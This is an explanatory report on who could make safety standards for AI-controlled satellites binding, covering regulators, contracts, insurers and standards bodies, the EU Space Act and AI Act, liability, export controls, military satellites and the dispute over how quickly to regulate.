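The US Department of Commerce runs the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), a civilian service that gives operators space-safety information. In August 2026 it had 70 pilot users, who together had more than 11,345 satellites, and accounts for the governments of ten countries. A single fleet as large as Starlink could account for most of those satellites, so the number of users better measures how widely operators have adopted the service.

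TraCSS does not decide which satellite moves or how much authority an operator gives its software. Oktenli wants to keep it that way, because the service could not account for each satellite's fuel, mission and ability to move if it treated every alert as an instruction. But if the operators of A and B receive the same accurate warning from TraCSS and have not agreed who moves, both may still raise their satellites by 500 metres.

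## Who could make common standards binding, and what stands in the way?

An agreement between two operators on which satellite moves does not bind a third, and a common way to test AI likewise binds only those who agree to it. To cover everyone, a standard needs a body that can impose it, but authority over spacecraft is split among agencies, regulators and governments that each control only part of what happens in orbit.

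### How a document becomes an obligation

The quickest way to make a standard binding is to write it into a contract. When ESA or NASA buys a spacecraft, it can require the supplier to follow a standard and refuse delivery if the supplier does not. But a contract covers only what the agency buys, so this would not bind a company that builds and flies its own satellites.

Regulators can make standards binding on private missions too, by attaching conditions to licences. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities, which most do through licences. Legislation can go further and apply to every operator that sells services in a market, including foreign ones, but it takes years to pass.

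Insurers could also make a recognised standard binding by refusing to cover AI-controlled satellites whose operators do not follow it. According to Reed Smith's *Out of this world policyholders in orbit*, regulators often require third-party liability cover before a launch, and licences under the UK's Outer Space Act 1986 can depend on it. At present, though, insurers would have little basis for choosing a standard, because they set terms from records of past losses, and few such records exist for learned controllers.

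The last route is adoption by national standards bodies. In Europe, an ECSS document can pass to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, and then to their national members. For example, CEN approved ECSS's general handbook on software engineering as a technical report in April 2022, and Slovenia then adopted an identical text, according to the Slovenian edition.

ECSS's machine learning handbook began the same process but does not appear to have completed it. The German standards institute's entry for the handbook lists a planned European number, prCEN/CLC/TR 17603-40-02, but no publication. Serbia's institute had opened a project to adopt the European report, but its entry for the handbook is marked "Project deleted", dated 5 June 2025. The European project may still be active, because a national body can drop its own project for other reasons.

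Adoption as a European technical report would make the ECSS machine learning handbook's advice better known but no more binding, because technical reports only provide information. CEN-CENELEC's *Space engineering. Verification guidelines* (2021), another ECSS handbook that became a European report, contains no requirements and therefore "cannot be made applicable". The planned scope of the machine learning report also excluded contractual provisions.

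### Who can require what

| Body or law | Whom it can bind | Present relevance to AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA and ESA | Their suppliers | Software requirements in contracts | Only missions they pay for |
| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Companies that launch or re-enter | Rules for automatic flight termination | No authority over satellites while in orbit |
| US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Satellites that need a US radio licence | Conditions on debris and collision risk | Its powers come from communications law |
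| UK Civil Aviation Authority | Launches from the UK and satellites run from there | Safety cases for launches | No safety case for satellites in orbit |
| Proposed EU Space Act | Operators that serve the EU | Could make technical standards binding | Not yet law |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI in the EU | Duties for high-risk AI | Does not list spacecraft control as high-risk |
| UN sustainability guidelines | Nobody | Advice on sharing data and avoiding collisions | Voluntary |

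#### The United States

In the United States, a company that wants to repair another firm's satellite needs the FAA's approval to launch and an FCC licence to use its radio, but neither agency has clear authority to judge its docking software. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a process for authorising such "novel" missions. That process could require evidence about onboard AI, though the order's main purpose was to speed up approval.

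The FCC can still achieve a lot through licence conditions. It made SpaceX report twice a year on how often its Starmind satellites act on a close approach, and it could require reports on wrong or needless automatic manoeuvres in the same way. A rule about how SpaceX trains a neural network would be easier to challenge in court, since it has little to do with radio. The FCC's decisions also affect people outside its jurisdiction. The Starmind approval threatens the European Southern Observatory's view of the sky from Chile, but the observatory can only object and has no veto. Gough (2026) reports the observatory's dismay in *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*.

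#### The United Kingdom

Britain already uses safety cases in spaceflight. Under the Space Industry Regulations 2021, anyone applying for a licence to launch from the UK must submit one showing that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable. For an orbital operator licence, which covers running a satellite, the regulator instead examines the mission's technical plans, including how the operator will avoid collisions and dispose of the satellite.

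British regulators therefore have experience judging safety cases, but not for the stage of a mission in which AI would do most of its work. Extending the safety case requirement to spacecraft that approach other satellites would be a fairly small legal step. Regulators would also need people who can find the weaknesses in an argument about a neural network. Bird & Bird's *Integration of AI offers opportunities for space applications* lists the treatment of AI in national space licensing among the open questions.

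#### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act on 25 June 2025 to create common rules on safety, cybersecurity and environmental sustainability. Kratos' *11 Months and 2 Revisions Later EU Space Act* reports that 14 of the 27 member states have their own space laws. Under the text governments were discussing in May 2026, European operators would need a certificate and foreign ones would have to register, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026). Operators that met the requirements would appear in a common EU register.

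The article that matters most for AI would let the Commission set binding technical specifications, which should build on UN guidelines, ISO standards and ECSS methods. If ECSS finishes its planned machine learning standard, the Commission could use this article to make it binding. However, the Council did not list AI among the topics for its discussions, so nobody has promised to use the article this way.

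The governments' text would also exempt companies that provide collision-avoidance services, as Gleiss Lutz point out in a comparison of the competing versions. A firm whose software recommends manoeuvres would then have no duties of its own under the Act. The satellite's operator would presumably have to answer for a model it may not be able to examine.

In December 2025, governments asked for a thorough rewrite of the Act with clearer lines of authority and lower costs, according to de Selding, in *Back to square one?* In May 2026 they judged the next version not ready either. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026) reported on 19 November that the European Parliament's industry committee had backed its own version by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and wanted to open talks with the governments. But SatNews' *EU Governments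 Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026) reported on 8 December that the governments had rejected another version. Parliament and the governments cannot settle a final text until the governments agree on a position.

The EU AI Act is already law but does little to regulate AI on spacecraft. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used as a safety component in road traffic, electricity supply or critical digital infrastructure. Steering a spacecraft is not on that list, although AI that keeps a satellite internet network running might count as digital infrastructure. The Act also exempts AI that serves only military purposes. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July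 2026).

#### The United Nations

In 2019, the UN's space committee adopted 21 voluntary guidelines for the long-term sustainability of space activities. It asked governments and operators to exchange contact details, share orbital data and check for close approaches throughout a satellite's life, but it set no test for AI. The committee works by consensus, so any member can block a text. The guidelines are useful for a future AI standard mainly because countries that disagree about much else have accepted them, so a national regulator can build on them without appearing to impose a rival's rules.

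### What standards groups and Asian governments have published

Three international groups have produced documents that touch on space autonomy. In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 24330, which sets out principles for rendezvous and satellite servicing. In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission produced a technical report on AI and functional safety, but it covers industry in general.

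The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), in which the main space agencies agree on data formats, has worked on how control centres exchange planning requests and schedules. That work would let an AI planner at one agency send its plan to another, but would not show whether the plan was safe. In 2024 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7009, a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, which covers far more than spacecraft. None of these documents specifies how much evidence a learned controller needs before it may fly.

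Japan has come closest to such a rule, but the parts are in separate documents. Its government issued guidelines in 2021 for licensing spacecraft that service other satellites. Its National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology publishes a guideline on machine-learning quality that bases the care developers must take on the harm their product could do. A Japanese regulator could combine the two. India's space authorisation body, IN-SPACe, published detailed procedures for approving private missions in 2024, and China has had a national standard on limiting debris since 2017. The Indian and Chinese documents cover missions and the debris they leave, but offer developers little guidance on neural networks.

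### Secret data and export controls

Any standard for AI needs evidence about how spacecraft fail, but the people who have that evidence often have good reasons to keep it secret. Telemetry can reveal a design's weaknesses to competitors and a satellite's capabilities to foreign armed forces. ESA released its telemetry benchmark only after concealing the missions' identities and the names of their measurements. As a result, outside engineers cannot easily tell whether a labelled fault makes physical sense, because they do not know, for example, which channel is a wheel speed.

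Sealed testing would avoid some of this loss. An operator could give its fault records to a trusted host, which would run other companies' detectors on them and release only the scores, much as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does in its new evaluation programme. Satellite operators accepted a similar arrangement for orbital data in 2009, when Inmarsat, Intelsat and SES founded the Space Data Association to pool their satellites' positions and manoeuvre plans under legal agreements that restrict how members use the information. Companies would probably want stronger guarantees for failure records, which are more embarrassing to share than positions.

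Regulators face a related difficulty after launch, when they can no longer visit the equipment. An article in the National Law Review warns that checks on AI in orbit depend on remote analysis and on what the operator attests. It recommends certification before launch, incident reports, and remote attestation, in which a computer supplies cryptographic proof of the software it is running. In another part of the same analysis, the law firm Jones Walker argues that an orbiting AI system needs clear limits on its authority before launch because operators cannot easily update or override it. The advice is sound, but it overstates the difficulty of making changes in orbit. Operators routinely send new software to satellites, and the InnoCube team could adjust its network's safety limits by radio. Frequent updates make certification harder, since the system in orbit may soon differ from the one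 the regulator approved.

Export controls can prevent the full findings of an investigation from being published. DART's crash in 2005 is one of the most instructive failures of spacecraft autonomy, but NASA decided that it could not release the full report because it contained technical information that US export rules restrict. The public summary explains the navigation loop and the gain setting well, but an engineer would need more detail to rebuild the accident as a test scenario.

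Investigators could reduce this problem by writing two documents from the start: one containing the protected design details, and a public version describing the fault, its timing and its effects in a common scenario format for a generic spacecraft. For DART, the public version might specify a velocity bias of 0.6 metres per second, a navigation filter that restarts when its estimates differ from the sensor readings, and a target that the spacecraft must not touch. Government reviewers would still have to clear it, but they would have much less to remove.

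### Military satellites

Governments do not want civilian regulators to control their military spacecraft, and many satellites serve both military and civilian users. This has helped delay the EU Space Act. De Selding's *EU Council, as expected, sends proposed EU Space Act back* lists national autonomy over military systems and the treatment of dual-use satellites among the reasons ministers gave on 29 May 2026 for not adopting the act.

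Andrius Kubilius, the EU's space commissioner, wants dual-use satellites to meet the same technical obligations as civilian ones. He argues that they create the same risks of debris and collision, and that different rules would encourage companies to evade the stricter ones, according to Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act*. His point about risk is hard to dispute, since a fragment from a military satellite does as much damage as one from a weather satellite.

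But identical obligations might require armed forces to disclose things they have reason to keep secret, such as when a reconnaissance satellite will move. A compromise could require the same independent safeguard and the same tests for a dual-use satellite, but have a laboratory with security clearance check them and publish only the result. The draft Act could accommodate this, because it leaves each government to arrange certification for its own operators. Other governments would have to trust the laboratory's result without seeing the evidence, which rivals are unlikely to do.

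### The legal risk of admitting a fault

Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state pays for damage that its space objects cause on Earth even if nobody was at fault. It pays for damage they cause to other satellites in space only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. The convention does not define fault, and nobody has tested what the term covers. When the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 and the American Iridium 33 collided in 2009, neither country brought a claim under the convention.

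A binding standard would make fault easier to prove. If the rules required an independent distance sensor and an operator flew without one, a lawyer could point to the breach. This helps victims, but it gives operators and their governments a reason to resist precise rules. The Council of the EU reports that EU governments have asked how the Space Act would affect their own liability under the two space treaties. The International Institute of Space Law treats the question as basic, and its *Final Report of the Working Group on Legal Aspects of AI* (2025) opens its legal analysis with the same two treaties.

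Safety cases make the problem worse, because good ones record defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong. Suppose engineers write that their docking network may misread a target in harsh glare, accept the risk and fly. If the spacecraft then collides with its target in harsh glare, that note could become evidence that the company knew of the danger. A company that never looked for the weakness would have no such note. An operator's lawyers may therefore advise it to record less, even though safety requires it to record more.

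American aviation has dealt with much of this by protecting particular records. Courts may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and controllers, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Victims can still prove negligence by other means, so neither arrangement removes liability for it. A space version could protect incident reports and recorded defeaters while leaving physical evidence open to the courts. Countries would have to pass matching laws, because a report that American courts cannot use as evidence might still be used in a French one.

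### The cost to small firms

Much of the cost of proving that software is safe is the same however many satellites use it. If certifying an AI navigation system costs €500,000, it adds 25% to the cost of a company's only €2 million satellite, but just €500 per satellite for a company with 1,000 identical ones. A strict common standard could therefore give an advantage to the operators of the largest fleets, whose behaviour most needs checking.

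European politicians have taken up the complaint. In the European Committee of the Regions' *Regions and cities demand mandatory role and simpler rules for SMEs*, local and regional leaders called for simpler space rules for small and medium-sized companies. The Parliament's committee voted to exempt these companies from calculating the environmental footprint of their missions.

That exemption is reasonable, but it would be a bad model for collision safety, because a small company's satellite can destroy a large company's as easily as the reverse. Requirements should instead vary with the danger. A small firm whose AI only sorts photographs should have to prove almost nothing, while one whose AI steers a spacecraft towards other satellites should meet the full standard. Public money could then reduce the cost of compliance, for example by funding a shared simulator, hidden test scenarios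 and time in a docking laboratory. Approving components separately from the spacecraft would also help spread the cost.

### Rival standards

Several groups already write standards for AI in aerospace, and governments see an advantage in having their own rules prevail. The Hoover Institution recommends that the United States promote its space-traffic standards abroad. The EU plans to admit foreign operators more easily if it judges their home rules equivalent. The Parliament's committee wants those judgements to expire after four years, with a single one-year extension, and to depend on European companies getting the same access in return. American officials are following the debate, and the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026) repeats the governments' list of open issues, including how to treat operators from outside the EU.

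A company risks having to test the same neural network twice, under different definitions of failure. The second test would be mostly wasted effort unless it used new scenarios rather than repeating the old ones in a different format.

Aviation has a good remedy in the joint machine learning standard from EUROCAE and SAE International. Space regulators could also accept each other's test results without adopting each other's pass marks. If a European laboratory reported that a docking network broke a safety limit in 2 of 5,000 simulated approaches, an American regulator could use that figure even if its own rules allowed only one such failure. Both sides would first have to agree on what counts as breaking a limit.

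### American limits on cooperation with China

Since 2011, an American law known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with the Chinese government or Chinese companies unless the agency gets special clearance. Supporters see it as protection against technology theft. The law also makes it hard for the two countries' engineers to agree directly on how their automated satellites should behave near each other.

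The need for common standards was clear by 2021, when China complained to the UN that its space station had moved in July and October to avoid Starlink satellites. The United States replied that it had seen no significant risk of collision and knew of no attempt by China to contact it beforehand.

In October 2025 Alvin Drew, a NASA official, said that China's space agency had contacted NASA for the first time about a predicted close approach between their satellites, and had proposed moving its own satellite while NASA's stayed put. Such an agreement prevents both satellites from moving. But people arranged this one for a single encounter, and two automated systems would need an agreement already in place.

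The Wolf Amendment restricts bilateral work between NASA and China's space agency, so international bodies are the natural place to agree on a common standard. Both agencies belong to CCSDS, and both countries take part in ISO and the UN's space committee. Such a body could define a standard message that means "I will move and you should stay" without any direct project between the two agencies. Sharing simulators or flight data on neural networks would be much harder, since export controls would also apply.

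### Slow standards and the dispute over timing

Standards take years to write. ECSS began work on its machine learning handbook in 2021, according to *Handbook* (Brauer, 2021), presented at an ESA conference that November. The draft went out for public comment in 2023, with the deadline extended to 6 October (ECSS, 2023). ECSS published the handbook in November 2024, but a year later the binding standard was still in production or planning. The number of Starlink avoidance manoeuvres quadrupled in about half the time the handbook took.

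One side of the dispute wants rules now. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* calls for guidelines on which manoeuvres a spacecraft may start by itself. Its example is an American early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit that has only seconds to evade an approaching threat and is separated from its controllers by "massive light-time delay". This overstates the delay, since a signal covers the 36,000 kilometres in about an eighth of a second. The conclusion still holds, because people would need far longer than a few seconds to understand the threat, agree on a response and send the command. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what the satellite may do, and without common rules each operator will decide alone.

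Fleet operators are already automating, and engineers and operators on a conference panel in February agreed that crowded orbits had left them no choice (White, 2026). That is too strong, since a fairly small staff could approve today's Starlink manoeuvres one by one. But a Eutelsat executive spoke of cutting more than 50 operators down to five. Once a company has reorganised its control room like this, a rule requiring human approval of each manoeuvre would be very expensive to follow, and the company would lobby against it.

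Martin Halliwell, a former chief technology officer of the satellite company SES, has argued for moving quickly. He had earlier warned in Halliwell (2026) that companies which cling to the old way of working may never catch up. In August 2026, Space.com published an opinion article by him. Its original headline, still on the author page *Martin Halliwell*, was to the effect that AI was ready to run spacecraft but the industry might not be. On that view, the industry's reluctance is a bigger obstacle than the technology.

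On 7 August, Space.com replaced the article with a significantly revised version, Halliwell's *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations*, which makes a more careful argument. A medium-sized constellation can get dozens of close-approach warnings a day, more than people can assess one by one. Halliwell expects people to supervise AI that handles the routine decisions, setting its rules and reviewing anomalies, and he thinks this is becoming the only workable way to run the largest fleets. He is a partner in a private equity firm that invests in space technology, so he has a financial interest in the change.

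The growth in traffic is a strong argument for automation but a weaker one for machine learning, because fixed rules can trigger thousands of manoeuvres, as Starlink's threshold does. It also doesn't show that AI is ready for every job in space. Tremper (2026) argued in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* that AI was not yet intelligent enough to navigate the unknown and keep human travellers safe. Tremper and Halliwell disagree less than their headlines suggest, since Tremper is writing about crewed voyages and Halliwell is mostly describing routine work on uncrewed satellites, with people still in charge.

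The other side of the dispute fears that an early standard would lock in a bad method. Neuron coverage, for example, looked like a natural replacement for code coverage when it was proposed in 2017, and a standard written the following year might well have required it. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that increasing the coverage produced tests that detected fewer defects. Such a standard would have made suppliers pay for worse tests, and the committee might have needed years to remove the requirement.

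Both fears are reasonable, but they concern different kinds of rule. Regulators could now require an independent safeguard, a time limit on acting without valid data and incident reporting, because these requirements do not depend on how a network works and are unlikely to become obsolete soon. A required test method or minimum score is much more likely to become obsolete. The FAA's launch rules offer a way to handle this, because they set the level of safety and let companies propose how to demonstrate it. In their guidelines, Neophytides and Vidal Franco similarly recommend bringing regulators in early and deploying AI in steps. However, regulators need enough expertise to judge each new method, and small firms may prefer a fixed checklist.

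### Why operators could agree on a warning message

The conjunction data message, the standard warning of a predicted close approach, shows that the space industry can agree on a common format. CCSDS published it in 2013, and ISO adopted it soon afterwards. Each message gives the time of closest approach, the predicted miss distance, and the two objects' positions, speeds and uncertainties. Before that, the US military used its own format for warnings, and an operator that also used another source had to write separate software for each.

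Agreement was easier partly because the format covers so little. It specifies how to record an uncertainty, but it sets no test for satellites to pass and leaves each operator to decide how much risk to accept. Compliance is also simple to check, since a computer either reads the file correctly or does not, and engineers can find the cause of a failure without a theory of neural networks.

Incentives helped too, because a shared format costs little to use and becomes more useful to each operator as others adopt it. The incentives for a safety standard are weaker, since the operator pays for all the extra tests while everyone nearby gets much of the benefit. The US military was also by far the largest supplier of warnings, so once it used the new format, anyone who wanted its warnings had to be able to read that format. No customer or regulator has comparable power over everyone who might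 fly a learned controller.

A correctly formatted message can still contain bad numbers, such as the understated uncertainties that SpaceX complains about. A common format for AI incidents or fault scenarios would probably be just as easy to agree on, but it wouldn't ensure that the data is accurate either. Agreeing on a maximum failure rate for docking networks would be far harder, because some companies would then discover that theirs exceeds it.
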